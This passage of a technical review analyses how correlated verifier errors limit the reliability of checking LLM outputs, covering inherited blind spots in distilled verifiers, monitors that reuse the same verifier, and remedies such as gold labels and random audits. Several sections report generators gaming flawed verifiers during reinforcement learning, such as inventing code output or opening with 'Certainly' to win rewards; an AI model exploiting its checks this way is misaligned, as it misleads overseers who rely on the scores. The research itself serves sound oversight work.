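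In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han drops the assumption that all wrong answers are equally easy to catch. Each wrong answer now has its own chance f of acceptance, which stays the same from check to check. For an arithmetic slip f might be 0.05, and for a proof with a subtle gap 0.95. An error with chance f passes k checks with probability fᵏ. The share of all wrong answers that pass is the average of this, E[fᵏ]. If a share a of the answers was right to begin with, and the checks accept all of those, then

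reliability = a / (a + (1 − a) E[fᵏ]),

where reliability means the share of delivered answers that are right.

When f varies across errors, more errors get through than independence predicts, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. The first check mostly removes errors with a low f, so the errors that reach the second check are harder to catch on average, and those that reach the third are harder still.

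Han's worked case keeps the average f at 0.3 and spreads the individual values so that two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. (The spread follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) The table starts from 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers:

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left if independent | Reliability if independent | Wrong answers left if correlated | Reliability if correlated |
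|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 76.9% | 300 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 91.7% | 153 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 97.4% | 95 | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.8% | 49 | 95.3% |
| 10 | fewer than 0.01 | over 99.99% | 18 | 98.2% |

The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those that reach it, and the fifth accepts 74%. After five checks, 4.7% of the delivered answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as expected if the checks were independent. Measuring only one check would not reveal this, because the first row is the same in both cases.

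Repeated verdicts from one model may be more alike than that. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model on hard multiple-choice questions. If verdicts were as correlated as those answers, then with the same average f, five checks would raise reliability from 76.9% to only about 82%.

### Errors that every check accepts

Some errors may have an f of 1, which means that the verifier accepts them every time. If they make up a share c of the wrong answers, E[fᵏ] cannot fall below c, and so

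reliability ≤ a / (a + (1 − a)c).

If half of the initial answers are right and the verifier always accepts 10% of the errors, the limit on reliability is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. All the checks together can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 10, slightly less than two independent checks would achieve in the example above. A better generator, with 80% of its answers right, raises the limit to 97.6%.

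Distillation can push a verifier towards this limit. In the earlier example, the teacher passes 10% of class A errors and 90% of class B errors, while its student catches every class A error and no class B errors. Suppose they check 1,000 right answers, 750 class A errors and 250 class B errors, and never reject a right answer. One check by the teacher leaves 300 errors and one by the student leaves 250, so the student looks better. Five checks by the teacher leave about 148 errors if its verdicts on each error vary independently, but five by the student still leave 250. Reliability is then 87% with the teacher and 80% with the student.

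A developer who compared the teacher and student on single verdicts would choose the student, and would then run four redundant checks. Sampling the student's verdicts instead of applying a threshold would restore the teacher's miss rates, and with them the benefit of repeating the check.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. A class B error gets past five checks by the teacher 59% of the time when every check must accept, and 99% of the time when a majority is enough. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more general point that repeating a check and taking the majority verdict makes the verdict more stable but does not change which answers the verifier tends to accept. Repeated agreement by a trained judge is therefore no evidence that the judge is right.

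### When more checks make things worse

Real verifiers also reject right answers. If each right answer has its own chance r of acceptance, the formula becomes

reliability = a E[rᵏ] / (a E[rᵏ] + (1 − a) E[fᵏ]).

In Han's second example, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers on average, and its acceptance of wrong answers is unchanged from the first example. After five checks, 181 of 1,000 right answers and 49 of 1,000 wrong ones remain, so reliability is 78.7%. The sixth check lowers reliability because it accepts about 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the remaining wrong ones. After 20 checks, reliability is down to 62.3%, although it would be almost 100% if the checks were independent.

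The decline depends on the two spreads Han chose. In this example, a fair number of errors are convincing enough that the verifier nearly always accepts them, but few right answers are clear enough to be accepted as reliably. If the balance were reversed, extra checks would keep helping.

When a system writes a new answer after every rejection, a verifier that accepts fewer right answers delivers a larger share of wrong ones, according to the precision formula that Lu and colleagues tested. Han's suggestion that false rejections only add time in such a system therefore seems too optimistic.

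### Estimating the correlation from repeated verdicts

A developer can estimate the correlation by having the verifier check each wrong answer twice. Let m₁ be the share of verdicts that accept, and m₂ the share of wrong answers accepted both times. The phi correlation between the two verdicts then simplifies to

φ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on each run, two independent runs would both accept 9% of them. If both runs instead accept 15.3%, the correlation between their verdicts on wrong answers is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.3.

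Finding the ceiling takes many more verdicts. Han simulated one verifier that always accepts a particular 10% of errors, which has a ceiling of 91%, and another that accepts the same errors 97% of the time, which has no ceiling. The two were hard to distinguish with five verdicts per error, but could be distinguished with 50. The difference matters little in practice for a short stack of checks, because an error with a 97% chance of acceptance gets past five checks 86% of the time.

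All of Han's tests use simulated data. With 4,000 simulated errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.27. A curve fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. But the simulated errors followed the same beta distribution that the fitted formula assumes, so the tests show that the estimate works if real verifiers behave this way, which is still unknown. The theory also assumes that every check has the same probability of accepting a given error, which suits repeated runs of one verifier better than a stack of different ones.

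### Cheap verifiers and convincing errors

Rajput and colleagues measured false acceptance with real models, in their system where a verifier passes a cheap generator's doubtful answers to a stronger model. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the verifiers were OpenAI models that were not given the answer key. On school mathematics, GPT-4o mini's false acceptance rate rose from 12% (95% interval 8% to 17%) on the smallest generator's answers to 55% (44% to 66%) on those of the 14-billion-parameter generator. The rates for the three largest generators did not differ reliably.

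A better generator can therefore send more errors to users than a worse one. Suppose the worse one is wrong half the time and the verifier accepts 12% of its errors. Then 6% of its answers are wrong and accepted. If the better one is wrong 20% of the time but the verifier accepts 55% of its errors, 11% of its answers are wrong and accepted.

On hard competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter generator, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a better verifier cancels the savings, since the expensive model then answers nearly half of the questions. But most of that cost comes from the generator's own errors. Even a perfect verifier would have sent 39% of the questions to the expensive model, and GPT-4.1 wrongly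 rejected only about 15% of the right answers.

### A monitor that uses the same verifier

Each rejection in such a system also produces a corrected answer from a stronger model. Rajput and colleagues tried to use these corrections to improve the generator. In each round:

1. The generator answers a new batch of questions and the verifier judges the answers.
2. A stronger model answers the questions whose answers the verifier rejected.
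3. The researchers retrain the generator on all the corrections collected so far.

They ran this loop on school mathematics, with the 7-billion-parameter generator and GPT-4o mini as the verifier. As reported earlier, the error rate in this run was about 3% by the verifier's count but 14% to 32% by the answer key. With a copy of the generator that received no training, the answer-key error rate stayed near 13%.

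The monitored figure stayed flat because it came from the verifier that had already approved most of the delivered answers. Any error in that verifier's blind spot is counted as correct when the answer is approved and again when it is monitored. An inherited blind spot would have the same effect if a developer used the teacher to monitor its student's verdicts. Only labels from outside the system would reveal the problem.

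The verifier's blind spot probably did not cause the rise to 32%. The generator trained only on questions it had found hard, with answers in another model's style. Rajput and colleagues tried two generators, with corrections from GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and a larger Qwen model, and the generator got worse in every version. As the corrections accumulated, it lost the ability to format its answers, and its measured error rate rose to 100%. The result with the 3% monitor also comes from a single run, so the gap between the two figures is more trustworthy than the rise from 14% to 32%.

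### The error floor

If such a loop did improve the generator, in theory it would still leave some errors. Let q be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong at the start. The verifier catches wrong answers making up q(1 − β) of the total, and these produce corrections. It accepts the remaining qβ, which never enter the training data. If training fixes only the kinds of error it has examples of, the delivered error rate settles at qβ. For example, if 40% of answers are wrong and the verifier accepts half of those, 20% of all answers would stay wrong however long the loop ran.

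Training on some errors may help with others too. Let γ be the reduction in accepted errors for each caught error that training removes. Then

floor = qβ − γq(1 − β).

Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a simple classifier as the generator and a verifier that approved everything within one region of the inputs. At the start, 33% of all answers were wrong and accepted, and about 10% were wrong and caught. The delivered error rate fell to 25% and stayed there, which makes γ about 0.83. The verifier's estimate of that rate was 4.6%. When the loop also treated accepted answers as correct training examples, the delivered error rate settled at 30%. With a perfect verifier, the delivered error rate reached zero.

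Some floor was almost certain in this simulation because answers in the blind region could never produce a correction, so the floor's size is more informative than its existence. No run with a real language model improved the generator, so the floor has not been tested outside the simulation.

The simulation also tested two remedies. Using four verifiers, any of which could reject an answer, lowered the floor from 25% to 14% but required four verifier calls per answer. Checking a random 40% of answers against the true labels, and training on the errors this exposed, lowered the floor only to 22%, since most of the audited answers lay where the verifier could already detect errors. The four simulated verifiers had unrelated blind regions. Real verifiers' blind regions overlap much more, even across companies, so using four of them would probably lower the floor less.

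### A strong generator can look like a relative

The rise in false acceptance with generator size cannot come from common lineage, because the verifier stayed the same and came from a different company than the generators. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to a gap in capability, because the errors that a stronger generator still makes are subtler. But a stronger generator also makes its errors on harder questions, and their experiment does not separate the effect of subtler errors from that of harder questions.

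Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, came closer to separating the effects of model family and generator strength. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, and compared error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is both a relative of this verifier and a stronger generator, so that pair alone can't show which factor mattered. But nearly all the verifiers, whatever their family, rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers when the generator was stronger.

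Another model searched the generators' answers for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer as the generators improved. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to carry the mistake through consistently, and the result reads like a sound solution. When the generator was strong, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o helped little.

Jin and colleagues found that models over-accept their own errors even after accounting for how convincing each generator's errors are, so lineage has its own effect. Anyone who tests a student on its teacher's work therefore has to separate the effect of lineage from the effect of convincing errors. The teacher is usually a strong generator, so a small verifier would miss many of its errors even if the two were unrelated. Switching to an unrelated verifier prevents only the misses caused by lineage.

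### Eight answers to one question

A verifier's verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the generator writes several answers to one question and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer then receives an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

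and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Occasional mistakes by the verifier should matter little if they are independent, since a group of eight would average most of them out.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The verifiers were programs that compared each answer with an answer key. Within a group, their errors had a correlation of 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). By the formula for effective votes, eight answers therefore carry as much information about a verifier's errors as about 1.7 independent answers (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)).

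The correlation was close to zero for answers with units attached, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. One likely reason is that answers to the same question tend to take the same form. If the answer is a fraction and the program misreads fractions, it will misread several of the eight answers.

But Xin did not separate this from question difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, also points this out. A verifier may make more mistakes on hard questions, which would produce a correlation even if its errors on any one question were independent. Xin also did not run any training, and programs that misread fractions are very different from a distilled critic that accepts unproved steps.

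Some combinations of verifiers should catch each other's mistakes, because different verifiers were best at different forms in Xin's comparison with human labels. Xin argues that adding verifiers would not help, because the correlation is between answers and not between verifiers. That is true of verifiers that make mistakes on the same forms.

### Why a persistent error does not average out

A verifier mistake that affects every answer in a group is fairly harmless in itself. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that question.

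Mixed groups are more dangerous. Suppose two of the eight proofs are right, three rely on an unproved statement and three are obviously wrong. A perfect verifier gives the right proofs an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A verifier that accepts unproved statements gives +0.77 to both the right proofs and the three that rely on an unproved statement, and −1.29 to the rest. Training then makes proofs that rely on unproved statements more likely, and the group contains more of these than right ones. The verifier will repeat its mistake whenever such a proof comes up, so neither larger groups nor more training cancels it.

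Random errors don't repeat consistently as errors from a shared blind spot do, which helps to explain why experiments that use them have reassuring results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming tasks and reversed every reward in randomly chosen groups. Reversing 20% of the groups changed the final score by less than one point, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

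So much noise did so little harm because the average advantage kept its sign. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, or 0.6A when p is 0.2. Reversing 10% of individual rewards seemed to do more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups, so correlation within a group is not the main danger. But Plesner and colleagues chose the affected groups anew each time a question came up, and they say this does not model a persistent blind spot.

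Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did test persistent errors. Their generators learned to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors slowed the learning but hardly changed where it ended. The researchers then made the verifier accept certain wrong answers every time:

- When it accepted answers close to the right one, the generator learned to get close. Within about 50 training steps the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving.
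- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the generator learned to begin that way. It still did most of the arithmetic properly, but accuracy levelled off early.
- When the word was "python", the generator learned to write code and invent its output. Accuracy fell almost to zero.

The false acceptance rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial rate, but the result got worse because the generator learned to aim too high or too low.

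The outcome depended more on how often the generator already produced the feature the verifier wrongly rewarded, and on whether answers with that feature were otherwise better or worse than average. Rare features that went with worse answers tended to disappear, while common ones led to collapse. A distilled verifier that accepts unproved steps would therefore be most dangerous for a generator that already writes many of them.

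Some persistent errors do little damage because the generator cannot learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which faulty tests accepted wrong programs. The training reward rose by more than eight points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Another study in their survey is closer to a blind spot shared by generator and verifier. Researchers replaced reference answers with the generator's own wrong answers, so the verifier rewarded the mistakes the generator tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced them all. The loss was steady, without a collapse, but these verifiers also rejected the true answers, which a verifier with a blind spot need not do.

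Plesner and colleagues also used language models as verifiers, asking them to predict which tests a program would pass. The generator scored 48.7% before training. Its best score after training was 90.0% with the real tests, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The small verifier still improved the generator considerably, but the generator's score later fell to 65.2% while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. A developer relying on those scores would have trained past the best point without noticing. The researchers did only one training run with each verifier, and neither verifier was distilled for the task.

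## What breaks the correlation?

A remedy can make a student more accurate without making it a better second check on its teacher. In the earlier example of 100 wrong solutions, the teacher passed 30 and the student passed 40, including 24 of the teacher's 30. Suppose better training removes 12 of the student's 16 other misses. The student now passes only 28 wrong solutions, fewer than its teacher, but it still repeats 24 of the teacher's 30 misses. To show that a remedy breaks the correlation, researchers have to count how many of the teacher's misses the student repeats. Most studies of these remedies report only accuracy, though one comes close to making that count.

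### Gold labels in place of the teacher's verdicts

A developer who has gold labels can check the teacher's verdicts against them before training the student, and drop or correct the wrong ones. If the teacher that passes 10% of class A errors and 90% of class B errors judges 1,000 errors of each class, dropping its wrong verdicts leaves 900 class A examples and 100 class B examples. The student no longer learns to approve class B errors, but it has few examples of them, and those may be the most obvious ones. Correcting the verdicts keeps all 1,000 class B examples, but someone has to write 900 critiques that the teacher could not write unaided.

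*Verify Less, Evolve More* combines the two approaches. Its critics beat Gemini, the teacher that wrote their critiques, and gold labels probably explain much of that. The critics read about a machine-learning program and a proposed change, and predict whether the change will improve the program's score, lower it or leave it the same. The gold label comes from running both versions. The researchers collected the training critiques in three stages:

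1. Gemini wrote eight critiques of each proposal without seeing the result. If any reached the right verdict, the researchers kept one of those. This settled 44% of the proposals.
2. If all eight were wrong, the researchers told Gemini that its most common answer was wrong and took eight more critiques. This settled another 32%.
3. For the remaining 24%, they revealed the result and had Gemini write a critique that led to it.

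The students first learned to imitate these critiques. Reinforcement learning on about 15,500 further proposals then rewarded each verdict that matched the real result. The table shows how often each model was right on about 500 held-out proposals of each kind.

| Model | Settled at stage 1 | Settled at stage 2 | Gemini needed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 39.8% | 27.6% |
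| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 46.8% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after imitation | 65.2% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 63.6% | 52.8% |

Gemini's low score in the last column means little because the column contains only proposals that Gemini repeatedly got wrong. It is fairer to compare the trained student with the untrained one. Training raised the student's accuracy by 18 points on these proposals and by 22 on the ones that were easiest for Gemini. A larger 35-billion-parameter student gained more where Gemini had failed (30 points) than where it had succeeded (23). If the students had inherited Gemini's errors, they should have gained much less in the last column.

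This is the best evidence that gold labels can keep a teacher's mistakes out of its student, but the researchers did not train a student on Gemini's uncorrected verdicts, so we don't know how many of the mistakes it would have copied. The scores also mix false acceptances with false rejections. Some of the gain may come from learning how often each result occurs. If Gemini predicts improvement too often, a student that learns the true frequencies will do better on precisely these proposals without understanding them.

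Gold labels also expose only the errors they cover. A proof that relies on an unproved statement can still reach the right final answer, so the teacher's mistaken approval will match the answer key and the example will pass the filter. The developer needs an expert or a formal proof checker (a program that tests every logical step) to catch the error.

### Testing a critique by acting on it

Another way to filter critiques is to see whether they help. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a small critic to train a larger generator:

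1. The generator answers each question eight times.
2. The critic comments on each answer. It does not have to solve the question or give a verdict.
3. The generator revises its answer with the comment in view.
4. The researchers keep the comment if the revised answer is correct and a rubric check finds the comment relevant and useful. The rubric is there because a revision can succeed for reasons unrelated to the comment.
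5. The generator trains to give, without the comment, the word probabilities that it gives with it. The cycle then starts again with new answers.

If the critic overlooks an error, the revised answer will usually still be wrong, so the filter discards the critique. The filter doesn't replace it with a correct one, so a class of errors that the critic always overlooks would disappear from the training data.

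The generators improved. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on a test of following precise instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 science questions in the best of ten training rounds, but fell to 39.3% by the last round. The researchers picked the best round using the same 121 questions, so part of the science gain is probably luck.

They did not train a generator on unfiltered comments, but a separate experiment without training suggests that filtering matters. The generator had four tries at each science question. At least one try was right for 74.8% of the questions without comments, 80.3% with a comment known to have helped before, and 68.2% with one known to have done harm. All these figures measure the generator's accuracy. Nobody trained a verifier on the comments that passed the filter and counted the misses it shared with the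 critic.

### Showing the teacher the answer

A teacher that overlooks an error may find it when it can compare the work with a correct solution. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used this to train a verifier without a larger teacher. Teacher and student were both Qwen3-8B, but only the teacher saw the reference solution. The student wrote a critique, and training moved its word probabilities towards those the teacher assigned to the same text. The student was also rewarded for correct verdicts. After training, it worked without reference solutions.

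The generator in the main experiment was also Qwen3-8B, so the verifier was checking the errors of its own base model, where shared failure is most likely. On hard mathematics problems, the generator revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds. It ended with the right answer 27.4% of the time with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. A trained verifier half the size did almost as well, with 26.4%.

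When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were about three to five times as likely to be right. Some of that comes from better feedback, which improves the solutions. But the trained verifier also did better when it only picked from independent attempts, without giving feedback, so its verdicts must have improved too. Wu and Raghunathan did not test it on an unrelated generator's errors, so it may have become better at spotting errors in general, with no special gain on those of its own base model.

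How the student learns from these critiques seems to matter. Wu and Raghunathan found no gain when the student simply imitated finished critiques. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. A small model wrote critiques after seeing the correct solution, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the answer key. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to imitate these critiques and used it to help choose among 16 solutions per problem. The chosen answer was correct on 55.5% of problems, no better than with a plain majority vote (55.7%) or a critic trained on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o (55.6%). After reinforcement learning, the verifier raised accuracy to 58.2%.

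A teacher that sees the answer while writing a critique can also rely on knowledge the student won't have. If the teacher objects to a step because the reference solution gets 12 instead, the student learns to object without a reason. Yang and colleagues therefore told the critique writer never to mention the correct answer. *Verify Less, Evolve More* describes a critic that explained a result convincingly after seeing it, and notes that this doesn't show the explanation is right.

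*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) supports this concern with an experiment on generators. Students rewrote their failed solutions with help and learned from the rewrites. Those given only the correct answer scored an average of 5.9 points lower than those given both the answer and a critique. They also scored lower than students trained with ordinary distillation, probably because they learned to state answers instead of deriving them. Students given only the critique scored just 0.85 points lower than those given both.

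The same study shows that a capable teacher can adopt another model's error. A 4-billion-parameter teacher continued a smaller model's failed solutions. On problems it could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it took over near the end of a failed solution. At that point, 35% of its continuations gave the smaller model's wrong answer. But when the researchers asked it to list the errors in these solutions without giving it the correct answer, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real, even where it almost never recovered. The study did not count the errors the teacher missed. Still, prompting a teacher to look for errors may eliminate some of its misses, as with the varied prompts for checking proofs.

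### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning rewards the student for matching the gold label, regardless of the teacher's verdict. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, this stage added 6.4 points on the proposals for which Gemini needed the answer and 3.8 on those that were easiest for it. We would expect this pattern if the rewards were correcting mistakes inherited from the teacher, though the difference is small. An answer key can show that a solution is wrong but not where the error is, and Wu and Raghunathan found that rewards for verdicts helped only slightly without the reference-informed critiques.

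A student that has copied a blind spot faithfully may be hard to correct this way. If the student gives 16 verdicts on a class B error, GRPO can correct it only when at least one verdict differs from the rest. When the student approves such errors 90% of the time, all 16 verdicts approve in 19% of cases. At a 99% approval rate this rises to 85%, and at 99.9% to 98%. Training on some corrected examples first would make the student reject these errors more often, giving GRPO more sets of differing verdicts to learn from.

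Verifiers can also learn shortcuts from their rewards. Yang and colleagues found that a verifier trained mostly on wrong solutions learned to reject everything, so they balanced the data. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, the accuracy of a critic that could reason in any form fell from 54.6% to 40.3% during reinforcement learning, as its analyses became shorter and more superficial. The accuracy of a critic that had to compare programs on a fixed list of criteria rose from 55.6% to 60.7%. A verifier that rejects everything shares no false acceptances with its teacher, so a test for shared misses also has to report false rejections.

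### Planting errors that the teacher misses

A developer who knows which errors the teacher misses can easily create gold labels by planting more of those errors. For example, an editor can delete the argument for one step of a correct proof. The label "wrong" comes from the edit, so even the teacher could do the editing. Someone still has to check that the deleted argument was needed, because a proof may remain acceptable without an obvious step.

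Suppose the training set has 1,000 natural class B errors and the teacher approved 900 of them. Adding N planted errors labeled "wrong" lowers the approval rate in this class to 900/(1,000 + N), which falls below one half once N exceeds 800. Correcting the labels of just over 400 natural errors would also bring the rate below one half.

Planting errors works only if the student treats planted and natural errors alike. If planted errors look different, the student can learn to reject those and go on approving natural ones. The earlier results on unsupported claims suggest this risk is real. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* includes two versions of its small critic, one trained on a model's real answers and one on synthetic data. Comparing such a pair on natural errors that the teacher misses would test whether planting works.

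### Combining teachers

A developer can also train one student on the verdicts of several teachers. Whether this removes a blind spot depends on how many of the teachers have it. Suppose three teachers judge each class B error independently. The table shows what share of the training labels for these errors would wrongly be "correct".

| Teachers' miss rates on class B | All verdicts kept | Only unanimous verdicts kept |
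|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20%, 20% | 43% | 36% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the student catches class B errors in the first row and misses them in the second. Keeping only unanimous verdicts helps when most of the teachers catch the error but hurts when they all tend to miss it, as does a majority vote among one teacher's own verdicts. Any filter based on agreement has this limit, including the one in AGDe-Judge. Models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so the second row is realistic, and only evidence from outside the models can reveal it.

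In *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, Feng (2026) tested several ways of combining teachers. The student, a model with only 64 million parameters, read restaurant reviews and decided whether they supported a claim, refuted it or gave too little information. It also decided whether the reviews were enough to answer a request for a recommendation. The teachers were three open models, Command R, Qwen and Granite, and each wrote one response to each of 4,330 training examples. A filter, trained on 353 examples with human labels, estimated how likely each response's decision was to be right. The filtered version dropped responses with low estimates, and the weighted version also gave more weight to responses with high estimates.

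The table gives averages over three training runs, on 267 test examples with human labels. The last column shows how often the student gave a definite answer when the evidence was insufficient.

| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Average F1 over five labels | Answered without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labels, no teacher | 58.8% | 0.586 | 43.4% |
| One teacher's explanations | 38.0% | 0.340 | 93.8% |
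| Three teachers, unfiltered | 46.8% | 0.345 | 63.2% |
| Three teachers, filtered | 66.0% | 0.530 | 13.5% |
| Three teachers, filtered and weighted | 63.4% | 0.477 | 13.5% |

The weighted version rarely gave a definite verdict. In two of the three runs, it answered "not enough information" to all 167 claims. Its highest probabilities for a definite answer in those runs were 0.542 and 0.545, just under the required 0.55, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed some verdicts. Across all three runs, it recognised an average of only 3% of the supported claims, compared with 79% for the unfiltered version, and it never recognised a refuted one. It still scored much better than the unfiltered version because "not enough information" was the correct answer for 89 of the 167 claims.

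The unfiltered version never recognised a refuted claim either, so using three teachers was not enough to teach the student that label. Feng did not compare the student's mistakes with the teachers', so the study does not show whether the student inherited these failures. It also does not isolate the effect of adding teachers, because most of the existing labels were of uncertain quality and each teacher had a different role. It does show that a filter can cut wrong approvals simply by stopping the student from approving anything.

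### A teacher unlike the student

Results from weak-to-strong training are relevant to the choice of teacher. In this method, introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small supervisor learns a task from gold labels and then labels examples for a larger student. Goel and colleagues tested it with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors. Students trained on gold labels instead averaged 86.3%.

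Goel and colleagues found that the students gained most on tasks where their original mistakes were least like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and the gain was −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is much more accurate than its student has more to teach and also makes different mistakes. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in the gains, compared with 72% before the correction. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that the student gains more when it disagrees more with the teacher.

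This is a reason to choose a teacher whose mistakes differ from those of the student's base model, because such a teacher can correct more of the base model's mistakes. But it is weak evidence about inherited misses. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy, and they measured similarity before training, which makes the student more like its teacher. Their students were also larger than their supervisors, whereas a distilled verifier is smaller than its teacher and probably less able to avoid copying its mistakes. A teacher that approves 90% of class B errors can pass on that blind spot even if the student was very different before training. The teacher's miss rate on the errors that matter most is therefore a better guide to inherited misses than its overall similarity to the student.

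### A second model at the time of checking

Instead of retraining the student, a developer can add a model from another family when checking answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to do this. The second model reads the answer without writing anything, and the researchers measure how surprising it finds the text. If it gives the answer's T tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise is

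exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

A one-token answer scores 2 if the second model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 100 if the probability was 1/100. Gorbett and Jana used AUROC to measure how well surprise separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, and it is 0.5 for guessing.

The experiments used pairs drawn from seven models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.60 for the generator's own uncertainty. Asking the second model outright whether the answer was correct scored only about 0.52.

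On these questions, the second model did not need to be more accurate than the generator to detect its errors. Its advantage in accuracy had almost no correlation with how well it detected them (0.12), and Qwen-7B detected the errors of the similar-sized OLMo-7B with an AUROC of 0.90. On TriviaQA's open questions, a stronger verifier helped. The correlation was 0.63, and pairs with a large gap in accuracy had an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Different training may be enough for a verifier to doubt a wrong option, but checking the answer to an open question takes knowledge that the generator lacks. School mathematics showed no clear trend.

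Gorbett and Jana credit the differences between model families, but their figures only partly support this. OLMo-7B answered 56% of the MMLU questions correctly and Qwen-7B 72%, so these "peers" of equal size differed in ability. A stronger model from the generator's own family can also be a better verifier than a weaker model from another family. When the generator was a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a larger Llama detected its MMLU errors slightly better than Qwen-7B did (0.82 against 0.79). The gap was much wider on trivia questions without a supporting text (0.94 against 0.74), though the larger Llama also answered more of those questions correctly than Qwen-7B did.

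The method fails when both models make the same mistake. The checking model's surprise rose sharply when only the generator was wrong, but not when both models were. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where the two are about equally accurate, surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Surprise is therefore a reason to look more closely at an answer, but its absence doesn't show that the answer is right. A different procedure, such as MirageCheck's neutral questions, may expose some errors that both models accept.

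### Running the real test when the verifier is unsure

Running a program gives evidence that does not depend on any model's opinion. It can be slow, so *Verify Less, Evolve More* reserves it for doubtful cases. The critic judges each proposal 16 times, and the system runs the proposal if four or more verdicts differ from the majority. When the researchers trained models to propose improvements using this rule, only 36% of proposals had to be run, so a budget of 10,000 runs lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller model's average score reached 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every proposal was run.

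On the benchmark, a similar rule sent about 30% of proposals to the real test and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. It missed the other 30% because the critic's verdicts on them nearly all agreed. A blind spot produces this kind of error. If a student approves class B errors 90% of the time, at least 13 of its 16 verdicts on such an error will be approvals 93% of the time, and the system will skip the test. If the student always approves them, the system will never test one. The system can still find these errors if it also tests a few of the confident cases at random.

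### Auditing a random sample

A random audit selects outputs to check by chance, without relying on any model. The developer samples from the outputs that the verifier accepted, since the hidden errors are among them, and checks each sampled output against a gold label.

If a share h of accepted outputs is wrong, a random sample of n contains no wrong output with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

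(1 − h)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − h).

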